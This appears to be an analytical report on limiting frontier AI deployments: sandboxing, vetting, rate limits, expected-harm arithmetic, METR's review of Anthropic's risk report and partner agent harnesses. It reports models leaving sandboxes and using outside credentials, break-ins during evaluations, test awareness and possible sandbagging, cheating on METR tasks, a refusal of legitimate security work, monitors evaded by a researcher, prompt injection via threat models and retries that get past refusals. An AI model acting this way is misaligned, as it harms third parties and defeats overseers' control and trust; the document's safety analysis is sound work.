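The company in the scanner example wants to restrain its own agent, so it can set the limits itself. A developer that distrusts its customers has less power to do this, because it controls only the software it runs. When a customer's program carries out a tool call, the developer can require the call to be in the right format, but cannot make the program check the call or run it in a sandbox.

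In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examined how four providers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, handled sandboxing in documentation dated 22 May 2026. Anthropic's command-line and text-editing tools specified only the form of a request, so customers had to supply the environment to run them in. Its tool for operating a computer also required the customer's own sandbox, though Anthropic provided a sample setup. OpenAI offered Sandbox Agents, a ready-made isolated environment with files, a command line and installed software, which Ansari considered the clearest example of a provider-supplied sandbox. The other providers mostly gave customers guidance on building their own.

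The difference between the two companies is smaller than this suggests. Ansari's entry on sandboxing leaves out the code execution tool that Anthropic runs on its own servers, and OpenAI let customers operate a computer through their own harness as well as the one it supplied. An optional sandbox helps careful customers but does not restrain those who choose to use something else.

Ansari also rated 20 ways of governing a model in use, including account checks, output filters and tool permissions. Thirteen were adequate against a malicious user with few resources. None was adequate against a state-level organisation that deploys the model in its own systems, and 17 were plainly inadequate. These ratings are mainly one researcher's judgements. A second person rated seven of the 20 and agreed exactly on five. But the overall pattern is hard to dispute, because an organisation that owns the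 sandbox a model runs in can remove its restrictions.

Ansari considers rate limits one of the three mechanisms that are partly effective even against such an organisation. The provider caps how many requests a customer can send and enforces the cap on its own servers. In the May documentation, Anthropic's standard limits ranged from 50 requests a minute for its lowest tier to 4,000 for its highest. A cap can slow a harmful agent, but it slows harmless agents just as much.

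Anthropic offers its code scanner in two forms. Customers can run a plugin themselves, in a Claude Code session, from their own command line or in GitHub's automation service, using whatever models their account includes. They can also use a managed product, Claude Security, which runs on Anthropic's systems. Only the managed product runs scans on Mythos, so customers who want those scans must let Anthropic run the scanning agent.

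### Many users and a narrow interface

Claude Security lets customers use a Mythos model without the vetting that direct use still requires. It entered public beta for customers on Claude's Enterprise plan on 30 April, using Opus 4.7, according to Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* (2026). Anthropic switched the scans to Mythos 5 on 21 August. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Enterprise customers can now use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security without joining the Cyber Verification Program.

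Anthropic's *Use Claude Security* explains how the product works. A customer connects up to eight repositories to a project. Claude reads the code and writes a threat model, a description of how someone might attack the system. It then scans for vulnerabilities, rechecks its findings and lists them with severity ratings, evidence and advice on how to fix them. Later it scans changes to the code.

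Customers receive these findings without direct access to Mythos. Each project's chat runs on a model that the customer's organisation already permits, as does any Claude Code session that a customer opens to work on a fix. A person must approve every patch.

Anthropic's argument that direct access carries the most risk is convincing when the risk is misuse. A Claude Security customer cannot quickly try many versions of a jailbreak on Mythos or connect the model to their own command line. Because Anthropic runs the scaffolding, customers also cannot give the agent more tools.

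Customers can still influence the scans by editing the threat model and adding documents, since Claude uses both to decide what to flag. Help Net Security's *Claude Security can now spot vulnerabilities that reappear in code* (2026) quotes Nathan Hunstad, director of security at Vanta, who found that the results matched his team's priorities better once the team had written its own risk policy into the threat model. A malicious customer could try to plant instructions in the threat model, the documents or the code itself. This would be much slower than steering the model in a chat, and the model would have to return its answer as a list of findings, but the interface does not prevent it.

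The findings themselves could help a thief who has a copy of the code, because each one explains how someone would reach and exploit the flaw. Owners need that explanation to judge how urgent the repair is. Anthropic's terms forbid scanning code that belongs to anyone else, including open-source projects, but its help page on connecting a repository doesn't mention any check on who owns the code. It therefore remains difficult to tell an owner from a thief, though the thief would need an Enterprise plan and could not get Mythos to write and test an attack on request.

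Restricting what customers can type does not limit the agent that does the scanning. Anthropic's help page describes an agent that adapts its analysis to each run and may work for hours, but it does not list the agent's tools, network access or permissions over the customer's repositories. According to Anthropic's *Getting started with Claude Security*, a guide from before the switch to Mythos, the scanner connected through the same GitHub app as Claude Code on the web, a product that both reads and writes code. The app may therefore have had permissions that a scan doesn't need. Anthropic may well withhold them from the scanning agent, but the guide doesn't specify whether it does.

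Those details could matter more than the interface. If the agent can only read one customer's code in a sandbox with no internet connection, a prompt injection in that code can do little except spoil the report. If the agent also has open internet access and a token that can change code, the same injection could lead the agent to leak or tamper with the code. The customer might see only an ordinary list of findings, in which case the narrow interface would be a disadvantage because it would hide the agent's steps from the person with most reason to check them.

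Anthropic's tests show why a model's permissions need attention separately from who can use it. Help Net Security reports that the company ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of them. The figure fell to 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. Most of the tasks were impossible to solve without leaving the sandbox, so these figures do not predict how often a code scan would go wrong. But Claude Security adopted Mythos 5 in August, and preventing customers from prompting the model would not have changed its tendency to go outside the sandbox.

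The newer model's result is much better, but the improvement may not carry over to real use. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 generated statements that they might be in a test more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Firm limits on the scanning agent's network access and credentials would reduce the possible damage either way.

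The same argument applies to the security products that partners build on Mythos 5, since customers of these products cannot prompt the model either. Anthropic says that it and its partners also have measures to check that the model stays within its intended task. But here a partner builds the product around the model, so the narrow interface restricts the partner's customers, while the partner has far more control over what Mythos can do.

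## Which risks each kind of limit reduces

A security firm with a few dozen approved staff can keep agents running day and night, so a short list of users does not guarantee that a model gets little use. Misuse requires a malicious person, whereas misalignment requires only a running model. A rough calculation therefore needs a separate formula for each risk:

- Expected harm from misuse = users × share who are malicious × harm each malicious user can do
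- Expected harm from misalignment = runs × chance of a harmful unsanctioned action per run × harm that the affordances allow

An unsanctioned action is one that nobody with authority over the agent approved, such as breaking into another company's server during a test. The second formula also counts a model's honest mistakes, because the server's owner suffers the same damage either way.

### A worked example

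Suppose a developer can release a model to the public or only to vetted organisations. Every number below is invented, and the totals cover one year.

| | Public release | Vetted release | Vetted release, 95% of runs offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Users** | 1,000,000 people | 200 organisations | 200 organisations |
| **Malicious share** | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| **Expected malicious users** | 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
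| **Runs per user** | 10 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| **Total runs** | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million, of which 500,000 have internet access |
| **Expected harmful actions, at 1 per 100,000 runs** | 100 | 100 | 5 |

Vetting cuts the expected number of malicious users from 100 to 0.1, which means roughly a 1 in 10 chance that the list includes at least one. The whole reduction comes from the shorter list. The malicious share is five times higher among the organisations, because each has many employees and counts as malicious in this example if any of them misuses the model.

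The expected number of harmful actions stays the same, because there are 5,000 times fewer users but each makes 5,000 times as many runs.

If only runs with internet access can harm anyone outside the organisation, cutting off the internet in 95% of runs would leave 500,000 connected runs, which would produce 5 harmful actions. The same limit on the public release would also leave 5 harmful actions, but the release would still have 100 malicious users.

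Nobody has a reliable estimate of how often models break into systems during ordinary work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes three break-ins that the company found by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts, but the break-ins occurred during cybersecurity evaluations, in which models practise attacks.

### Changing the assumptions

The vetted release looks better or worse if the assumptions change. These figures are invented too.

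| Change to the vetted release | Expected harmful actions |
|---|---|
| No change | 100 |
| Staff stop half of the harmful actions in time | 50 |
| Each organisation makes 5,000 runs instead of 50,000 | 10 |
| Each run has ten times as many steps | About 1,000 |
| 95% of runs are offline, but each offline run keeps a tenth of the risk | 14.5 |
| 95% of runs are offline, but the connected 5% carried half of the total risk | 50 |

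A professional security team may well supervise its agents better than a hobbyist would. But to match the internet limit in the example, the vetted organisations would have to stop 95% of harmful actions. Supervision on this scale has to be mostly automatic, because an organisation with 50,000 runs a year makes about 137 a day, and a person who spent ten minutes checking each one would need almost 23 hours.

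Restricting who can use a model also reduces the risk from misalignment if it leads to fewer runs. This is plausible when a handful of researchers try out a model, but less so when large companies build it into their daily work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives some idea of how much a restricted group can use a model, though chats and agent runs aren't directly comparable because a chat usually involves far less. A developer that wants fewer runs can cap them directly with a quota.

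Longer runs, by contrast, increase the risk. Suppose each step an agent takes has a 1 in 10 million chance of being a harmful unsanctioned action. The chance of at least one such action is then about 1 in 100,000 in a run of 100 steps, as in the worked example, and about 1 in 10,000 in a run of 1,000 steps. Vetted security firms probably do more of these long runs than the public does, because testing a company's whole network takes many more steps than repairing one program.

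Under the internet limit, covered in the last two rows of the table, an offline agent can still write a dangerous flaw into code that engineers later install on a public server. An organisation that connects only 5% of its runs will presumably choose the tasks that most need a connection, such as testing a live system. Those could easily be the riskiest runs, so disconnecting the others may reduce risk less than the example suggests.

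Vetted users may also have fewer safeguards, which increases the harm each malicious user can do. If a malicious insider at a vetted organisation could do 1,000 times as much harm as a malicious member of the public, the expected harm from misuse would be the same for the vetted release as for a public release with ordinary safeguards. That multiplier is less extreme than it sounds, since Claude Opus 5.5 failed every cyber challenge under the ordinary safeguards but succeeded in most attempts under the safeguards for vetted penetration testers. If the public release had equally weak safeguards, the expected harm would still be a thousand times lower for the vetted release.

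Safeguards may sometimes stop misaligned actions too. A filter that blocks exploit code can interrupt an agent that has begun an attack nobody requested. The models in Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents were being tested without the usual cyber safeguards, as is standard in such tests.

The same number of harmful actions may also do more damage when only vetted users have access. Anthropic chose many of its partners because millions of people depend on their software. A mistake in a power company's systems could do much more damage than one on a hobbyist's laptop, although such companies may have better backups, which would offset some of the difference.

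### One severe event

A rare catastrophe can account for most of the expected harm. Suppose each of the 100 harmful actions costs $10,000, for a total of $1 million a year. If there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that one action causes $10 billion of damage, the expected annual cost rises by $10 million, ten times the cost of all the ordinary incidents together. In most decades no such catastrophe would happen, so a developer could not learn much about this risk from a good safety record.

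Harmful actions may also come in clusters, because every copy of a model has the same weights and many copies may work in similar environments. All four incidents in Anthropic's assessment happened in evaluations that the same partner had built. An average of 100 harmful actions a year could mean very few in most years and thousands in an occasional year.

The average number of malicious users has a similar weakness. A bored employee and a foreign intelligence service each count as one user, though the intelligence service could do far more damage. The average also leaves out anyone who isn't on the approved list, such as the outsiders who gained access to Mythos Preview in April.

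### The case for verifying users

Neither formula includes the harm that a model's users prevent. Security teams use these models to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them, so a release that slightly increases misuse may still reduce the total number of successful attacks.

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*, an action plan from April 2026, argues for verifying users. It rejects both unrestricted release and confining advanced cyber models to a few selected organisations. OpenAI argues that criminal groups will adopt whatever tools they can get, that even mid-range models already help them, and that advanced cyber abilities will almost certainly spread around the world. It wants to use the temporary lead to equip as many trustworthy defenders as possible, including small hospitals and water utilities, which it hopes to reach through security vendors and other intermediaries.

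Under the plan, identity checks, monitoring and other conditions get stricter as a model becomes more powerful or more permissive. OpenAI also looks for compromised accounts and can reduce quotas or withdraw access if the risk rises.

The same reasoning counts against tight limits on the tools a model can use. These limits slow down a defender who needs to run code to confirm a flaw, but they don't affect an attacker using a downloaded model.

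Anthropic also verified defenders but admitted far fewer at first. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says in a reply reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company had Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger cyber safeguards. He says that many companies secured their systems in the meantime, and that Anthropic probably lost a significant part of its lead of several months by waiting. OpenAI's Fouad Matin, by contrast, told Axios that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity.

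The two companies disagree about how large the number of users in the misuse formula should be. With the invented malicious share of 1 in 2,000, a list of 10,000 vetted organisations would include 5 malicious ones on average, compared with 0.1 on a list of 200. OpenAI's approach is better if the extra 9,800 organisations prevent more harm than the malicious ones among them cause. That seems plausible when most of the added organisations protect systems that attackers already target, though nobody has measured it.

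OpenAI's argument is much weaker on misalignment. The conditions in its plan help establish that a customer is honest and that nobody else is using the account, but they do not prevent an honest customer's agent from attacking the wrong server. Lower quotas would reduce the number of runs, but OpenAI presents them as a response to rising risk. OpenAI wrote the plan before the testing incidents that Anthropic disclosed from July onwards, and a plan written today would have more reason to cover misalignment.

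### The case for starting with affordances

The chance of a harmful action per run is the hardest number to estimate in either formula. It depends on what a model tends to do when it has the opportunity, which researchers have no dependable way to measure. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues in a blog post that developers overstate how reliable their alignment assessments are. Models are probably aware that they are being tested, and some might deliberately underperform.

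This uncertainty is the main reason Stix and colleagues at Apollo start with affordances, permissions and the deployment context. Suppose the true chance lies anywhere between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 1,000. The vetted release in the example would then produce between 10 and 10,000 harmful actions. With 95% of runs offline, the range would be 0.5 to 500. The developer still would not know how many to expect, but there would be a twentieth as many. Vetting users more strictly would not change the range unless it also led to fewer runs or better supervision.

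Apollo's approach also works for plain malfunctions, which Stix and colleagues argue would still occur occasionally even if researchers solved the alignment problem. They also recommend checking whether a failure could spread between connected systems. The formulas don't account for such spread because they treat each harmful action separately.

Tight limits on what a model can do also hamper defenders, and a malicious user who controls the scaffolding can remove them. Stix and colleagues also warn that future systems may manipulate poorly informed users into granting more affordances and permissions, so a limit that people can relax on request may not last.

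Toh and Jain favour combining the two kinds of limit. They would place each system in one of three access tiers according to its capability, its autonomy, the domain it works in, and its declared use and safety record. If these factors point to different tiers, the strictest one applies. A system that can act for long periods with delegated authority moves towards the strictest tier even if its test scores are moderate, because autonomy multiplies the consequences of any single misuse or malfunction.

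It is right to consider a model's autonomy when deciding who gets access to it. But the strictest access tier relies mainly on vetting organisations, identifying users, logging use and being able to withdraw access. If the vetted organisations run the model as often as the public would have, and nobody reads the logs in time, the expected number of harmful actions does not fall, so someone still has to limit what the agent can reach.

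### When neither limit is enough

Both formulas assume that the limits hold. The worked example assumes that 9.5 million runs never gain internet access, but a model that could reliably break out of its sandbox, or persuade an engineer to connect it, would turn them back into connected runs. A developer can therefore rely less on the 95% figure as models become more capable.

The chance of a harmful action might also be far higher than in the example. A badly aligned model might look for an opportunity to cause harm in every run, and it would have many across 500,000 connected runs. If one success were enough to cause lasting damage, reducing the number of opportunities by 95% might hardly delay that damage.

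Stix and colleagues expect society to reach a "state of vulnerability", in which advanced systems have, or could obtain, enough resources, access and ability to cause a loss of control. Misalignment or a malfunction could then trigger that loss of control. They think society is highly unlikely to avoid such a threat forever, but they recommend testing, monitoring, technical constraints and emergency plans to contain it for as long as possible.

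David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before resigning this autumn. In remarks quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he calls alignment a science problem and says of the companies, "we don't know how". He wants new science before anyone builds significantly more capable systems. For today's systems, he wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection so that one human error does not cause a disaster.

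Mowshowitz agrees that this would be a great improvement but thinks it would not be enough for superintelligence. Similarly, Toh and Jain's framework includes a capability boundary above which nobody should build or deploy a system, whatever the access rules.

The limits can still be useful now. A sandbox that a future model could escape may hold a current one, and a failed escape may alert the developer to a problem. Judging how long that will remain true is difficult and depends on what current models can do.

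### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assessed the company's models as of 15 July, including Mythos 5 and an unreleased model that was slightly more capable overall. One part considers whether a model with powerful affordances inside an organisation could use them to cause a catastrophe, for example by sabotaging safety research or secretly running copies of itself. Anthropic rated this risk as low. According to The Next Web, it had rated the risk as very low in February.

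Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately evade the company's oversight. Much of the remaining argument depends on this claim, because the absence of evidence for severe misalignment is much more reassuring if a model cannot hide its misbehaviour.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for the independent evaluation group METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

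They had reasons to doubt both. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one existed. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

In a June progress report, METR (2026) described how one of its researchers had defeated Anthropic's monitors with modest effort. METR judged that this would have been very hard for the models of the time. The monitors were therefore adequate only as long as the models were worse at evading them than a skilled person.

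The October review has limits as evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, though it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Outsiders cannot check the withheld examples. Still, the reviewers accepted Anthropic's risk rating while rejecting much of the support for it, so they had little obvious reason to exaggerate the weaknesses.

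METR's reasoning also shows that the misalignment formula omits a factor. The harm from an action depends on the model's skill as well as on what its affordances allow. A model may have access to a company's whole network and still be unable to plan and conceal a long campaign of sabotage. In that case, its limited skill prevents the catastrophe, even if its permissions are too broad. The same model could still break into an unprotected server, which takes much less skill, so smaller incidents can be frequent even when the risk of catastrophe is low.

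As models improve, their limited skill will provide less protection, and the tools and access they are given will matter more. Restricting outside users would not remove the risk, because a developer's own staff also use its models. Anthropic considered catastrophic harm less likely from external use than from internal use.

METR's conclusion covers only the models Anthropic had by mid-July, and this kind of protection may not last long. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on much more non-public data. It agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated AI research. If models are starting to speed up the development of their successors, a developer may have less time to strengthen its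 safeguards before models can defeat them.

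## What a partner's agent software adds to a restricted model

A model that is safe mainly because its skill is limited becomes less safe when others can get better performance from the same weights. Partners with API access can do this because they write the scaffolding. Mozilla and Cloudflare, two of the organisations that received Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, have described the systems they ran it in.

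### The parts of a partner's system

A partner's software can let a model run code, open other files and find out whether its answers were right. Without that software, if an engineer pastes one file into a chat and asks whether it contains a security flaw, the model can only read the file and give an opinion.

| Part | What the software does | What the model can now do |
|---|---|---|
| **Loop** | Returns each result to the model and calls it again | Correct a mistake after seeing its effect |
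| **Tools** | Searches files and runs code | Test a suspicion instead of only describing it |
| **Stored notes** | Saves plans and findings for later calls | Continue a job too long for it to hold in view at once |
| **Parallel agents** | Starts many copies on different parts of a job | Cover a large body of code |
| **Repeated attempts** | Starts a failed task again | Solve a task that it usually fails |
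| **Automatic checking** | Tests the results and discards bad ones | Deliver mostly sound results without a person reading every draft |

*Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes how Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, tried models with and without a way to run tests. In early experiments, GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 could only read code and report suspected flaws, and too many reports were wrong for Mozilla to use the method on a large scale. In Mozilla's later harness, the model writes and runs a test case, then discards the suspected flaw if the test doesn't reproduce it. Mozilla credits the improvement to both better models and better harnesses, so its experience doesn't show how much the harness contributed alone.

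A tool that runs code also lets a model make more tools. ARC-AGI-3 is ARC Prize's set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes GPT-6 Astra playing them in a harness with a sandbox for running code. For a maze game, the model wrote a navigation program, then one for combat, one for predicting the movements of patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what happened. ARC Prize saw no attempt to escape the sandbox. Still, a partner who approves only a code interpreter may end up with an agent that uses several programs no person has read.

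### The effect of memory

The same games give a clear measure of how much stored notes help. GPT-5.6 Sol had done badly on them, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of this to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

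OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, which summarises the earlier part of a long conversation so the model can continue from the summary. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

ARC Prize later tested GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. The standard one carries forward only the notes the model saves, while the adapted one preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *Results* also lists a score of 100% for the later GPT-6.2, from November.

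| Model | Standard harness | With retained reasoning and compaction |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| **GPT-6 Astra** (best scores) | 62.7% | 99.9% |

GPT-6 Astra's score depended more on the harness than on the amount of reasoning. It ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard harness, depending on the reasoning setting, but reached 96.7% in the adapted harness even with reasoning set to "none".

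Part of the gain comes from removing a limitation of the standardised test setup. OpenAI already uses both settings in ChatGPT and Codex and recommends them to API customers, so a partner would probably have them on from the start. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize defended its setup as a fair way to compare companies' models. That makes it suitable for a leaderboard, but a developer deciding whether to give a model to a partner should look at the higher score, because the partner has good reason to use the better harness.

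### The effect of a larger budget

Each turn of the loop uses tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A tester has to stop each attempt at some point, but a partner may let an agent run for much longer.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that it estimates would take a human 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit.

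A smaller token budget would have hidden this result. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished the simulation with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI saw a similar effect on shorter cyber tasks. It estimated the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. For the best models, this length rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours when AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens.

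The model also changed during this period. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. Each version had only ten attempts, so some of the difference between them may be luck. But the newer version also completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and the first version had never completed it.

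Long attempts can be cheap. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which covers models released up to November 2025, an attempt limited to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. About 8% of the tasks were solvable only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million. At the average price, $10,000 would buy about 1,000 attempts. Newer models may cost more per token, but a large company could easily outspend most testers.

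A bigger computing budget didn't help on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, where every model's score levelled off within the usual budget. AISI suspects that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, as in programming, mathematics and cybersecurity. The simulated networks were easier targets than many real ones because they had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

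### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If an agent has a chance p of succeeding in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With a 30% chance per attempt, the chance that five attempts all fail is 0.7^5, or about 17%, so the chance of at least one success is about 83%.

| Chance per attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
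|---|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 5% | 10% | 39% |
| **10%** | 41% | 65% | 99% |
| **30%** | 83% | 97% | Almost 100% |

Copies of a model tend to fail on the same tasks, so real attempts are not independent. Suppose a model always solves 3 of 10 tasks and never solves the other 7. Its average success rate is 30%, but after five attempts at every task it has still solved only 3. If it instead has a 60% chance on half of the tasks and no chance on the rest, the average is again 30%, but five attempts at each task would solve about 49% of them, well short of the 83% expected if every attempt had an independent 30% chance.

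Attempts can also affect one another in other ways. On a real network, a failed attack may alert the defenders, who then make the next attack harder. But an agent that leaves notes about why it failed may give the next agent a better chance than it had.

Starting again also uses budget that could have gone into one longer attempt. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches at a fixed total budget. Splitting the budget between separate attempts helped most on question-and-answer tests and least on tasks such as programming, where the agent changes an environment that persists from one step to the next. This is plausible, because a fresh attempt at such a task throws away the work already done. Letting the model submit several answers within a single attempt, by contrast, improved results on all five benchmarks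 in the main experiment.

Repeated attempts help a partner only if someone or something can recognise a success. In one version of the experiment, McFadyen and colleagues told the model whether each answer was correct. This feedback mattered most on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. A partner looking for unknown flaws has no answer key, so it must build a checker.

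An agent may also learn to satisfy the checker without doing the job. METR (2026) encountered this when estimating the length of task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considers neither figure a robust measurement. A partner whose software cannot detect cheating would see something closer to the higher estimate.

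More runs make a harmful accident more likely, even without a checker. In the earlier example, which uses invented figures, one vetted organisation does 50,000 runs a year, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful action. If the runs are independent, the organisation has about a 39% chance of at least one harmful action in a year. An evaluation of 100 runs would have only a 0.1% chance of observing one.

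Agent software can also get past a model's refusals by repeating requests. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview came without the additional safeguards of publicly available models but still refused some legitimate security work, though the same request could get a different answer in another run. If a model refused a certain request 70% of the time, independently on each attempt, software that tried five times would have an 83% chance of at least one acceptance. An ordinary rule to retry failed tasks could have this effect by accident, without anyone writing a jailbreak. Cloudflare concluded that such refusals are too inconsistent to be a complete safety boundary and that models for general release need further safeguards.

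### Mozilla's system

Mozilla first fixed a group of Firefox flaws that Anthropic had sent it in February 2026. It then built its own harness on its existing fuzzing infrastructure, which tests software with large amounts of unusual or malformed input. The first experiments used Claude Opus 4.6, and engineers watched the agent in a terminal while they adjusted its instructions.

Once this worked well, Mozilla ran many agents in parallel on temporary virtual machines, which are simulated computers. Each agent looked for flaws in one file and saved its findings to shared storage. The rest of the system removed duplicates and tracked each flaw until a fix reached users. Mozilla's engineers had to adapt this part closely to Firefox and adjusted it repeatedly as the first reports came in.

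Mozilla credits Mythos Preview with 271 of the flaws it fixed in Firefox 150, and rated 180 of them as high severity. In April it fixed a total of 423 security flaws, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Some of the others came from outside reports, other models and fuzzing. The agents made finding flaws much faster, but engineers still wrote and reviewed the patches, and more than 100 people contributed code.

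Mozilla describes replacing one model with another as trivial once the system exists. This is convenient for a defender, but it also means a new model can inherit every tool and permission its predecessor had. An engineer who accepted those permissions for Opus 4.6 might not have accepted them for a more capable model, yet swapping models doesn't require anyone to review them again.

### Cloudflare's system

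Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure for millions of applications, used Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own code repositories. It had earlier given an ordinary coding agent a whole repository and asked it to find vulnerabilities. By Cloudflare's estimate, one agent session could usefully examine perhaps 0.1% of a 100,000-line repository before its context window filled up. Condensing the earlier text to make room then risked losing findings, so Cloudflare divided the work between many agents.

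1. An agent reads the repository with the help of subagents, describes how the software fits together and draws up a list of tasks.
2. About fifty agents work on the list at once. Each looks for one kind of flaw in one area and has several subagents of its own. It can compile and run test code in a separate working directory.
3. Another agent, with different instructions, tries to disprove each finding. It cannot report new findings.
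4. The system merges duplicates and sends poorly covered areas back for another search.
5. If a flaw is in shared code, further agents check which of the programs that use this code expose it to outsiders. Each exposed program gives rise to new tasks for step 2.
6. An agent writes a structured report and submits it to a database.

Each of the fifty has several subagents, so a couple of hundred agents may be working at once. They also create some of their own work, because the fifth step adds tasks that no person individually requested.

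People remained responsible for the results. Cloudflare put every vulnerability through its normal validation and repair process. It did the research in a controlled environment and only on its own code. When it let the model write patches, a few fixed the original flaw but broke something else the code depended on. Cloudflare doesn't give a total number of flaws, so its results are harder to judge than Mozilla's.

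Cloudflare also tried other leading models in the same harness, and they found many of the same individual flaws as Mythos Preview. The harness therefore made several models useful, but the other models usually failed to show how several minor flaws could combine into a serious one, which Mythos Preview could do.

An agent in these systems that is allowed to examine only one file on a temporary machine has less freedom than a coding assistant on an engineer's laptop. The risk comes more from the number of agents and what they share. Neither company's account specifies which internet addresses its agents could reach or which credentials they held, and those details would largely determine how much damage a misbehaving agent could do.

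### What the release documents assessed

In June OpenAI's preview customers received GPT-5.6 Sol through Codex and the API, so they could build systems of this kind too. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports tests of several risks that matter for agents, including whether the model would overwrite a user's changes while completing a task, whether it asked for confirmation when operating a computer, and how well it resisted known prompt injections. In agentic coding tasks, GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5, but still rarely. In cybersecurity tests, Sol could not carry out a complete attack on a hardened target by itself.

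Some of the other tests covered conversation. To forecast how often Sol would produce forbidden content, OpenAI had it write a new version of the last reply in past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5. This method is sensible for ChatGPT because it uses what people really type, but it reveals little about how Sol would behave as one of fifty agents in a partner's code.

In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that benchmark thresholds cannot capture every use or combination of tools, and gives this uncertainty as one reason for stronger safeguards and a phased release. It also acknowledges that no evaluation can represent every product configuration, multi-step attack or real-world workflow, so it has a process for quickly reproducing and fixing newly discovered jailbreaks. That process is useful when a user wants something forbidden, but it helps much less when an honest partner's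 agent has a credential it shouldn't have.

### How much did nobody consider?

Developers can reply that they and outside testers already use demanding setups. AISI gave Mythos Preview network access and 100 million tokens for each attempt. OpenAI reported how Sol's performance changed with the amount of reasoning, and it launched Sol with an "ultra" mode that uses subagents. It is therefore unsurprising for a partner to connect the model to a command line and run it for hours.

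Partners also receive these models to build such systems. By June, Anthropic knew that Glasswing partners were scanning whole codebases with Mythos Preview and that many also used it to write patches. The partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic had developed tools to help them search faster, and it began offering those tools to other trusted security teams on request. Because Anthropic supplied parts of the harness, it can hardly claim that it did not expect partners to use one.

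This reply is largely right about the kinds of tools partners add. Mozilla and Cloudflare describe code execution, stored findings, parallel agents and automatic checks, all of which a competent developer would have expected. Neither account describes a type of tool that everyone seems to have overlooked.

The argument for testing partners' software before release is less convincing for particular configurations. Cloudflare used Mythos Preview to improve its harness and adapt it to the model's strengths, so nobody could have tested that version before Cloudflare had the model. Mozilla's pipeline existed before Mozilla received Mythos Preview, so the developer could at least have asked about it beforehand. But there were roughly 200 partners by June, and each could change its software at any time, so complete testing before release was not realistic.

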